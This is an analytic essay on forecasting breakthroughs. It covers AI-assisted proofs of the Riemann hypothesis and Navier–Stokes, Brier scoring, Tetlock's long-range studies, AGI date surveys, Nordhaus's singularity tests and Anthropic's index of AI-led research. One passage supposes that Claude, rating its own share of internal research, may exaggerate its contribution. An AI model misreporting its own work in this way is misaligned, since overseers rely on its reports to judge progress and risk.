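Experts roughly anticipated the Navier–Stokes result. Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had agreed it would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) mentions a growing sense of anticipation, based on recent breakthroughs in the surrounding field and on better technology. Neither remark gives a year, and both date from after the announcement, so they are weaker evidence than a forecast recorded beforehand.

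Most recorded forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved were far too late. The median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was in the 2040s in July 2026 and had moved to 2035 just before the announcement of a proof, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Thirty-five days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested "maybe 2050" and said that the problem needed something beyond current AI.

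A median of 2035 doesn't rule out an early proof. With a constant rate and a half-life of nine years, the chance of a proof within 40 days is about 0.8%. When asked about a 40-day window, Claude gave 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its estimate was close to the 0.06% that Bergal's historical rate implies. That would have been a reasonable answer in 1990, but by November 2026 AI had already changed the rate.

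Professional forecasters did somewhat better. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with strong records of past predictions, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Based on the historical rate, the chance that any of five problems would be solved in the last few months of the year was less than 1%. The forecasters had evidently noticed that the rate was rising, but not by how much.

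In September the mathematician Andrei Sobolevsky guessed in a column for RTVI that people would solve most of the remaining Millennium problems within five to ten years. He admitted that he could easily be wrong and said that all of them might even be solved by the New Year. The next one was solved about two months after the column.

A few people were closer. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and Schwartz won $200. In July 2026 a social media user called Myk wrote a story in which the hypothesis fell on 21 November, the day of the certification. In the same story, the halting problem and Gödel's theorem collapsed the following February, although mathematicians proved both results long ago. Among thousands of such posts, some will have the right date by luck.

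Secrecy made the forecasters' task harder. According to Alpöge's own timeline, as Mowshowitz summarises it, he finished a more general version of the proof on 16 November, four days before he announced it. For those four days, Metaculus users were estimating the date of something that had already happened. Claude later identified a similar mistake in its own forecast. It had not considered that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

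### Can a laboratory now buy a proof?

If a company can choose a hard problem and pay for its solution, the date of the discovery depends mainly on the company's budget and when it decides to start. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes looked much like this. The work began on 1 September and produced a proof with a Lean translation by 6 September, although the problem had been open for about ninety years.

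But OpenAI chose a problem that experts already thought was nearly ready to be solved, and it started after hearing rumours of a related success. Its agents produced about 300 billion tokens, the units in which language models write text, and only about 130 billion of these went into Navier–Stokes. The rest went into other problems. Some of that work succeeded, on simpler equations, but outsiders do not know how many other attempts failed, so they cannot calculate what OpenAI's spending achieves on average.

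Perhaps AI has solved only the problems that were easiest for it. Suppose that there are 1,000 open problems, and that a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 of them and a 0.5% chance of solving each of the other 900. If researchers run the same model three times, each time on the problems still unsolved, they should expect about 55 solutions, then 29, then 17. The first run would look like a breakthrough, but extrapolating from it would overestimate how many problems the later runs would solve.

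The evidence so far points more towards improving models than towards a shrinking supply of easy problems. If AI were mainly using up easy problems, we would expect the success rate to fall, but DeepMind's teams solved 0.6% of the Erdős problems they tried in January and 2.5% in May. The comparison is loose, because the second team considered only problems already written in formal logic.

The Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence because people had named it in advance as a problem whose solution would show AI had become formidable, so companies could not have picked it afterwards for having turned out to be easy. Some people reply that an early solution shows the problem was easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares, whom Häggström quotes, accepts this but adds that radically more efficient AI algorithms may then also be easier to find than expected.

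Soares's point is a good reason to widen one's estimates, but mathematics differs from most research in that a computer can check a finished proof without any experiment. A laboratory can therefore generate huge numbers of attempts and keep the one that works. Testing a new way to train AI, by contrast, often requires an expensive training run. The ability to prove theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

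By his account, Alpöge guided Claude to the right setting by combining two different ideas, and Claude then far outpaced him near the end. Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields. Alpöge's description sounds more like a new connection, since the argument descends from a known method for a simpler version of the hypothesis. If that is right, many of the necessary ideas already existed and the main task was to find the right combination, and more computing can speed up that sort of search.

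P versus NP may now provide a harder test. Within a week of the Riemann announcement, the price on a prediction market for a solution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks the rise was an overreaction but that 5% had been too low. If AI has mostly been solving the problems that suited it, the new price is probably much too high.

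## How forecasts of breakthroughs have scored against forecasts of dated events

Matt Schwartz won his bet that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, but one success doesn't show that he is a good forecaster. Researchers have to score many forecasts by the same rule to find out whether people are worse at predicting breakthroughs than elections or border changes.

### How to score a forecast

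The most common rule is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability f, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is (f − x)². Lower scores are better. For a forecast of 90%:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

If an event has probability p, the rule gives a forecast of f an average score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Lower scores are better, and the average is lowest when f equals p, so forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating their confidence or by hedging.

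A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. If all the rain falls in one half of the year, someone who says 60% in that half and 0% in the other is equally well calibrated but scores 0.12.

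The Brier score is less informative about rare events. Claude gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being proved within forty days, while the Metaculus median implied roughly 0.8%. It was proved, so the forecasts score 0.999 and 0.984, which are nearly equal even though one probability was sixteen times the other. A logarithmic score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them better, at 7.6 and 4.8.

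### Why questions about timing are harder to score

If a forecaster says how likely an event is to happen by the end of 2030, we can score the forecast then, whether or not the event has happened. But nobody can fully score a forecast of when the event will happen until it does, which may take a century.

Judging forecasts only by the questions that resolve first is also misleading. Suppose forecasters correctly give 100 possible breakthroughs, each with a half-life of twenty years, a median date twenty years away. After five years, about 16 will have happened, all at least fifteen years before the median date. Anyone checking only those 16 will conclude that the forecasters were far too cautious, although every forecast was right. Averaging only the solved conjectures causes the same error.

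The bias is reversed when everyone is forecasting the same event and it has not happened yet. If one person in 1960 expected human-level AI by 1980 and another expected it by 2060, a researcher in 2012 could score the first forecast as wrong but could not yet score the second.

One solution is to ask for the probability of a breakthrough by each of several dates and score each answer when its date arrives. This gives earlier feedback, but the answers aren't independent, so one mistake about a breakthrough may produce several bad scores.

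### Political forecasts up to twenty-five years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has done the best-known work on forecasts of dated events. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that specialists struggled to beat either people from other fields or simple extrapolation from past frequencies on questions such as whether a leader would stay in office. They were also less accurate on questions about the more distant future.

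In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) notes that the accuracy of expert forecasts in Tetlock's book declined towards chance, but by less than he had assumed when he first heard the common claim that the book shows such forecasts to be worthless after five years. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project mostly used questions that closed within six months. According to notes that Open Philanthropy published with the review, ordinary participants did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead.

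Some of Tetlock's earliest questions ran for twenty-five years, and the last came due in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. The table gives the Brier scores. The base-rate forecast assigns every case the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

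| Topic and horizon | Cases that changed | Base-rate forecast | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

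The scores get worse with time, partly because more cases had changed after twenty-five years than after five, which makes the questions harder for everyone. Comparing the errors with those of the base-rate forecast allows for this. At twenty-five years, the nuclear specialists' error was still only half the base-rate error. On borders, the forecasters' error rose from two-thirds of the base-rate error at five years to nearly nine-tenths at twenty-five, so they had lost most of their advantage.

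The nuclear specialists did well because they could tell likely cases from unlikely ones. On average, they gave a 72% chance to countries that declared a bomb within twenty-five years and 9% to those that did not. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

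This is evidence of long-range foresight, but there isn't much of it. The nuclear results depend on just three countries, and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose variables that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. They also point out that one nuclear war before 2022 would have erased the specialists' advantage. And the nuclear forecasts didn't depend on anyone inventing something new, since Pakistan and North Korea were trying to repeat what other countries had done decades earlier.

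In larger collections of forecasts, differences in question difficulty can hide the effect of distance on accuracy. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* examines 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a website for hobbyists. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.162 for predictions less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead, probably because people asked easier questions about the distant future. Accuracy on any single question can still improve as the date approaches. Events also happened less often than people expected, especially at long range, perhaps because people find it hard to give a plausible story about the future a probability as low as 5%.

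### Forecasts of new technology

Technology forecasts are harder to score because they are often vague. Working for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser tried to assess old long-range forecasts and found it difficult to learn much from them. For instance, forecasters in 1964 expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet fulfilled this in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Forecasters that year also expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but didn't say what a machine would have to do to qualify.

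Most of his examples of precise forecasts concern quantities that people already measured. For example, a 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual level was about 370. The forecast was within 3% of that level, but it overestimated the rise by about a quarter. Scoring only forecasts precise enough to check may therefore leave out many predictions of inventions, because forecasters could not yet say exactly what they were predicting.

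Few old forecasts came with probabilities, so researchers usually report a hit rate, the share of predictions that came true. The rate depends on what they count as a hit. George Wise (1976) studied more than 1,500 predictions that Americans made between 1890 and 1940, and counted a prediction as a hit if what it described had happened or was in progress. Fewer than half were hits, and experts did only slightly better than non-experts.

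In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) had a panel of experts judge the list, and they considered about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in the underlying technology. Engineers could see that chips were getting cheaper every year, and much of what Kahn and Wiener predicted for computers needed little more than that.

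If "very likely" meant 85% and half of the forecasts in a field came true, the average Brier score would be 0.37, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Kahn and Wiener were therefore overconfident outside computing, even if many of their ideas were good.

In a collection of technology forecasts, Fye and colleagues (2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation were best at predicting when. A hit rate combines these two skills. Their finding fits the rest of the record well, but Muehlhauser found that this study and similar ones shared many of the problems he describes. The follow-up he commissioned from the same team treated every forecast as a prediction that something would first happen in a particular year, which doesn't suit forecasts about the level of a quantity. Open Philanthropy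 advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

Computer chess allows a rare direct comparison between expert forecasts and trend extrapolation. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked 43 participants when a program would beat the human world champion. *When Will AI Be Created?*, Luke Muehlhauser's article for the research institute MIRI, reports that one named the correct year, 1997. Thirteen expected the win between 1992 and 1995, twenty-eight between 1998 and 2056, and one said never. Ray Kurzweil, who extended the trend in chess ratings, was almost exactly right. But chess had two decades of regular progress and a known threshold, the world champion's rating, while forecasts of a singularity have no such threshold.

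### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known study of AI forecasts, draws on 257 predictions published since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the 50% date if there was one, and the median expert's answer if the prediction came from a group. He also labelled each forecaster as an expert or a non-expert.

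The experts often disagreed by fifty years or more. Of their 62 predictions, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 predictions (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 had also clustered at roughly that distance. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped.

They also tested the popular joke that AI researchers expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the joke has little support.

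In Armstrong and Sotala's study, experts and non-experts gave similar predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The study is often cited as showing that experts are no more accurate than anyone else, but it could not measure accuracy directly because human-level AI had not arrived. An expert and a non-expert can make equally distant predictions on average even if the expert knows much more about which approach will work. Armstrong and Sotala accept that experts might still be more accurate, though they think the similarity suggests both groups were guessing in the same way.

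Armstrong and Sotala had other reasons to expect poor forecasts. Researchers who study expertise have found that people learn to judge well when they face similar tasks repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster gets this feedback every day, but someone predicting the first human-level AI may never get it. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which is progress through money and hard work, from insight. Managers can estimate grind fairly well, as video game release dates show, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem.

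The cluster of forecasts at about twenty years looks especially bad because AI seems to stay the same distance away. Forecasts would show the same pattern if AI had a known, constant chance of arriving each year. But nobody knew that chance, so each decade without success should have lengthened the estimate unless progress elsewhere had shortened it. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, found little difference between the waits that people predicted before and after 2000. Either progress happened to offset the lack of success, or many forecasters learned little from the delay.

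The sample probably favours early dates, since someone who expects AI soon has more reason to write a book about it. The same guide compared public statements with surveys of similar groups and found that the surveys gave dates up to 23 years later. In one of the oldest surveys, published in 1973, the most common answer for adult-level machine intelligence was more than fifty years, though many other respondents expected such machines within twenty. The most common answer has held up, since 2023 passed without any generally accepted human-level AI, but it was very easy to get right because it covered everything from 51 years to never.

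### The tournament that underestimated AI

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast risks from AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in these subjects and others were superforecasters. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's later report, covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

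Both groups underestimated AI, as the table shows. The first three rows concern scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts. The last concerns a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

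| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad takes place every year, so its date was known in advance. The forecasters misjudged whether anyone would have built a good enough system by then, which was the part of the question that depended on a discovery.

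These four results are not fully independent, because all of them depended on language models improving quickly after 2022. A forecaster who missed that would have missed all four. The specialists' better record on AI is some evidence that expertise helps, but it could also come from a general enthusiasm about AI during three years of fast progress. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

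The forecasters expected too much of other technologies. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, depending on the group, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million, about a thirtieth of that.

Individual participants did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably and may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it was not better than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

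An average score over such questions can hide the ability to identify which breakthroughs will happen. If three of 100 possible breakthroughs happen, a forecaster who gives each no chance scores 0.030 on average, where lower is better, and one who gives each the correct overall rate of 3% scores 0.029. A third forecaster, who gives a 50% chance to each of six candidates, including the right three, and no chance to the rest, scores 0.015. The third forecaster is far more useful, but the first scores almost as well as the second, and would have scored better than the second if fewer than two of the breakthroughs had happened.

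The organisers also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risks to trust. They found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about catastrophe by 2100, so a good score on three-year questions is little help in choosing between forecasters who disagree about that risk.

### What the published dates refer to

Forecast dates for general AI depend heavily on how it is defined. In the largest survey of researchers, which AI Impacts ran in late 2023, the combined forecast of 2,778 respondents was a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year earlier, the date for the same question was 2060. For the full automation of every occupation, the date in the 2023 survey was 2116. The 69-year gap between two such similar events shows that the wording problem Yudkowsky pointed out in the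 earlier survey persists.

Other surveys set lower thresholds. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes one about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The combined answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. MIRI reports a smaller set of interviews from around the same time about AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The median answers for the same probabilities were 2025, 2035 and 2070. Both forecasts gave a 90% chance that such a system would come after the first date, so the lack of one in 2022 or 2025 would not refute either.

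Robin Hanson asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years, and most said 10% of the way or less. At that rate, the rest would take about 200 years, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, far longer than researchers say when asked for a date. The contrast suggests that many researchers did not base their dates on the progress they had seen, although a steady rate is a poor assumption if progress is accelerating.

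Metaculus avoids some of the vagueness by specifying tests. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass a form of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. A second question has stricter requirements, including assembling a model car. The median dates for these two questions have usually been years apart, so quoting "the Metaculus date" for AGI makes little sense without naming the question. Forecasters can also push back either date because a test is awkward, even if their expectations about AI research haven't changed.

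The 2022 tournament used a human judge instead. Participants estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030, which the superforecasters put at 1% and the specialists at 9%. A judge can handle cases that a written test does not cover. But as Open Philanthropy says of this method in general, participants must forecast the judge's psychology as well as the technology. If Bostrom set a very high standard, he could say no in 2030 even if most people would say AGI existed.

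All of these definitions differ from the transition itself. A machine could pass every test on Metaculus without speeding up AI research much, and AI research could accelerate before any machine can assemble a model car.

### Comparing the two kinds of forecast

None of the studies above directly compares forecasts of scheduled events with forecasts of breakthroughs. The 2022 tournament comes closest, because the same people answered questions about slow-moving trends and about new abilities, but the organisers did not separate the two kinds. As of 2019, Muehlhauser had found no study that scored a large, varied set of long-range forecasts without serious limitations.

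Tetlock's Brier score of 0.05 and Albright's hit rate of under a half are not comparable, so they are not evidence that politics is easier to predict than invention. Most countries on Tetlock's list did not acquire nuclear weapons, so even a forecaster who gave every country a probability of zero would have scored 0.12 at twenty-five years. Kahn and Wiener chose events they expected to happen and gave no probabilities. In a fair test, the same people would give probabilities for both kinds of event, with similar base rates and the same deadlines.

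The indirect evidence suggests that people forecast best when they can list the candidates and measure how close each one is, as the nuclear specialists could with weapons programmes and Kurzweil could with chess ratings. They do worse when the event depends on something new working first. This difference doesn't closely match the one between politics and technology, since border changes were hard to predict twenty-five years ahead and computing was easier to predict than other fields thirty years ahead.

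The errors also go in both directions. Many early AI researchers named dates that were decades too soon, most of the chess programmers who missed the right year guessed too late, and a single group of forecasters in 2022 expected too little of language models and too much of green hydrogen. A forecaster therefore can't correct a date for the transition by always moving it later or always moving it earlier. Widening the range is a better correction. In 2013 Muehlhauser wrote for MIRI that nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. If the hazard rate is constant, those limits allow any half-life between about 17 and 194 years.

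## What evidence would show that the transition is close

If the half-life could be anywhere from 17 to 194 years, the chance of the event in the next three years could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. To narrow that range, a forecaster needs something measurable now that would look different if the transition were close.

### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation is evidence for a near transition only if it is more likely when the transition is near than when it is not. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is. Suppose a company releases a model that writes better poems than last year's model. We would expect this about equally whether the transition is three years away or thirty, so the ratio is close to 1 and the forecast should hardly change.

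Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives the transition a 5% chance of happening within three years, which is odds of 1 to 19. They then observe something that is four times as probable if the transition is that near as if it is not. The odds become 4 to 19, and the probability rises to 4/23, or about 17%. This is a large change, but they should still expect no transition in that time. They would reach 50% only if the observation were 19 times as probable.

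Several reports can easily count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a laboratory reports that AI does more of its research, that its engineers work faster, and that its models' test scores are rising more steeply. If the reports were independent and each multiplied the odds that the transition is near by 4, together they would multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability from 5% to 77%. But one good model could produce all three. Anyone who already knows about that model will expect its users to say they work faster, whether or not the transition is near. If each of the other two reports multiplies the odds by only 1.2 once the first is known, the probability rises to 23%.

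Critics have long asked believers in an intelligence explosion what would lower their estimate. The demand is fair, because anyone who counts an observation as evidence that the transition is near must count its absence as evidence against that. Suppose an observation has an 80% chance of occurring if the transition is near and a 20% chance if it is not. Its likelihood ratio is 4, and the ratio for its absence is 20/80, or a quarter, so its absence cuts a 5% estimate to 1.3%.

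If a machine of human intelligence failed to improve itself, that would count against believers in a singularity, but nobody can observe this until such a machine exists. Some believers expect progress to look ordinary until just before the transition. Ordinary progress is then no evidence against their view, but they also have little reason to cite it as support. Sceptics, too, should be able to name a result that would surprise them next year. People can always argue afterwards about what an achievement means, as Yudkowsky warned in his fire-alarm essay, so it helps if both sides write down their likelihood ratios beforehand.

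### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. He proposed a set of tests that use ordinary economic statistics to look for signs of its approach, and applied them to American data.

His tests depend on whether information technology can replace other inputs to production, such as labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, then as computers and software improve, companies switch to them so heavily that this information capital earns a growing share of income. If it is below 1, labour and other scarce inputs limit growth, and better computers eventually make little difference.

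Let α be capital's share of income, and let g be the yearly growth rate of output Y, capital K, labour L or the productivity of capital A. Then

g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L)

As α approaches 1, slow labour growth stops mattering. Output then grows as fast as effective capital, and because some of that output becomes new capital, growth keeps speeding up. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers and capital that becomes 10% more productive each year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about seventy years. By year 80, wages were rising by 200% annually, even though workers' share of income was shrinking.

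The table gives his six tests and their results.

| What he measured | What the model predicts near a singularity | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | Elasticity above 1 | About 1, so ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | About 1% a year in 2000–14, far below its 1950s peak |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Rising by about half a point a year since 2000 |
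| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising, but slowly |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rising, if official figures miss gains in computing | No broad acceleration |

Only the two tests of rising shares were positive. Nordhaus extended those trends and estimated that the singularity was about a hundred years away or more. A revised version in 2021 reached the same conclusion. According to a forum summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, it also examined wages, whose growth was slowing, and the price of capital, which was falling only slowly outside computing.

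The tests are good evidence that the American economy was not already accelerating, but much weaker evidence about how long it would take to start. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth becomes explosive when capital's share reaches about 80%. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share rises with the fifth root of effective capital per worker. Raising capital's share from 40% to 80% multiplies that ratio by six, so effective capital per worker must grow by a factor of 6⁵, or nearly 7,800. This takes about 73 years at 13% a year, but only about eight if effective capital per worker triples every year. Tripling is surely too fast for an economy whose capital is largely buildings and vehicles. Still, the date depends heavily on a growth rate that AI might change by an amount we cannot estimate from the old data.

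Nordhaus also gives an example of why productivity statistics might react late. Replacing two pilots with one doubles the labour productivity of flying a plane, but replacing the last pilot raises it without limit. Similarly, machines could do most of the work in AI research while people still slowed the rest, and national statistics would hardly change.

If the transition begins inside a few laboratories, unremarkable productivity figures are almost as likely three years before it as thirty years before it, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. A sudden rise in productivity would be stronger evidence that the transition is close, although Nordhaus points out that it could have other causes. The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, published a report that found no good reason in economics to dismiss the possibility of explosive growth this century.

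### Interest rates as a forecast

Financial markets might react before productivity does because investors act on what they expect. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer, or to die soon, have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

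A standard formula in economics expresses this as

r = ρ + θg + h

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption and h is the yearly chance of extinction. θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1, g is 2% and h is zero, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain of 20% growth, the rate would be 21%.

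Real interest rates on thirty- to fifty-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues wrote. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, develops the same argument for AI that speeds up growth and AI that might kill everyone.

Low interest rates would rule out that investors confidently expect the transition, but not that they give it a modest probability. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 20% in ten years, and otherwise expect it to stay at 2%. If growth jumps, they will be so rich that a bond paying out in thirty years will be worth almost nothing to them, so they value it today at about 90% of its usual price. Spread over thirty years, this discount raises the yearly rate only from 3% to 3.3%. Even a 50% chance raises it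 only to 5.2%. Ordinary changes in government borrowing could easily hide a rise of 0.3 percentage points, and many people who take the transition seriously would give it no more than a 10% chance over a decade.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory on the grounds that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on the kind of growth. If growth mainly means more of what people already buy, they have less reason to save. But if it brings something new and valuable, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, they may save more to afford it. The extinction half of the argument is doubtful too. Somebody who expects a 20% chance of disaster may well plan for the other 80%, because their savings will matter only if the disaster doesn't happen.

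Even if the theory is right, interest rates measure what investors believe. Investors read the same announcements as everyone else, so if rates rose after a laboratory published good results, a forecaster who counted both the results and the rise would be counting much of the evidence twice. Rates would be more informative if they moved before any public news, since that might mean people with private knowledge were trading on it.

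### How much AI research machines do

The most direct evidence comes from inside AI laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development. On one such test, which asks a model to reproduce the results of a published paper, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. The test measures a useful ability, but not how much AI sped up anyone's research.

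In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index. Its scale, developed by Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts of a task under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

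IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company grouped about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings. If Claude tends to exaggerate its own contribution, the copy that assigned the ratings may well share that bias.

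The jump from 1% to 26% also doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to AL4. The index also doesn't measure speed. Suppose the 26% refers to working time, Claude now does this part instantly, and people do the rest at their old pace. Research would then go at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If the share were 90%, the limit would be ten times as fast, so gains near the top of the scale raise the limit far more than gains near the bottom.

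Counting agents is even less informative. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. But reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Agent hours can therefore increase without advancing research, as when an agent runs all night and produces a report that nobody reads.

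OpenAI made a more qualitative claim in *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post. It announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still directed the work and chose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. The announcement is weaker evidence than the data behind it because OpenAI both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

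Ramez Naam drew nearly the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's data. In a September post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he read the company's record of real research tasks as flat. Both could be right if agents became useful for tasks of a certain length but then stopped progressing to longer ones. Such agents would be valuable assistants but poor evidence that the transition is close, since the loop requires each generation to take over more of the research.

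### Whether research has become faster

In an intelligence explosion, progress would speed up, so measuring the rate of progress is more useful than measuring how much work AI does. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for such a speedup. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause.

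In its August risk report, Anthropic said that it did not think its models had reached this point. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic then changed its position, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) shows from the documents for the company's planned stock market listing. In an earlier filing, Anthropic said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and in one dated 10 November it said that it had. It based the later claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. On 9 November, it had written that its newest public model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company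 was uncertain. The statements of 9 and 10 November are consistent, but they mean that the second is partly a forecast, so anyone who uses it as evidence for their own forecast is to some extent just agreeing with Anthropic.

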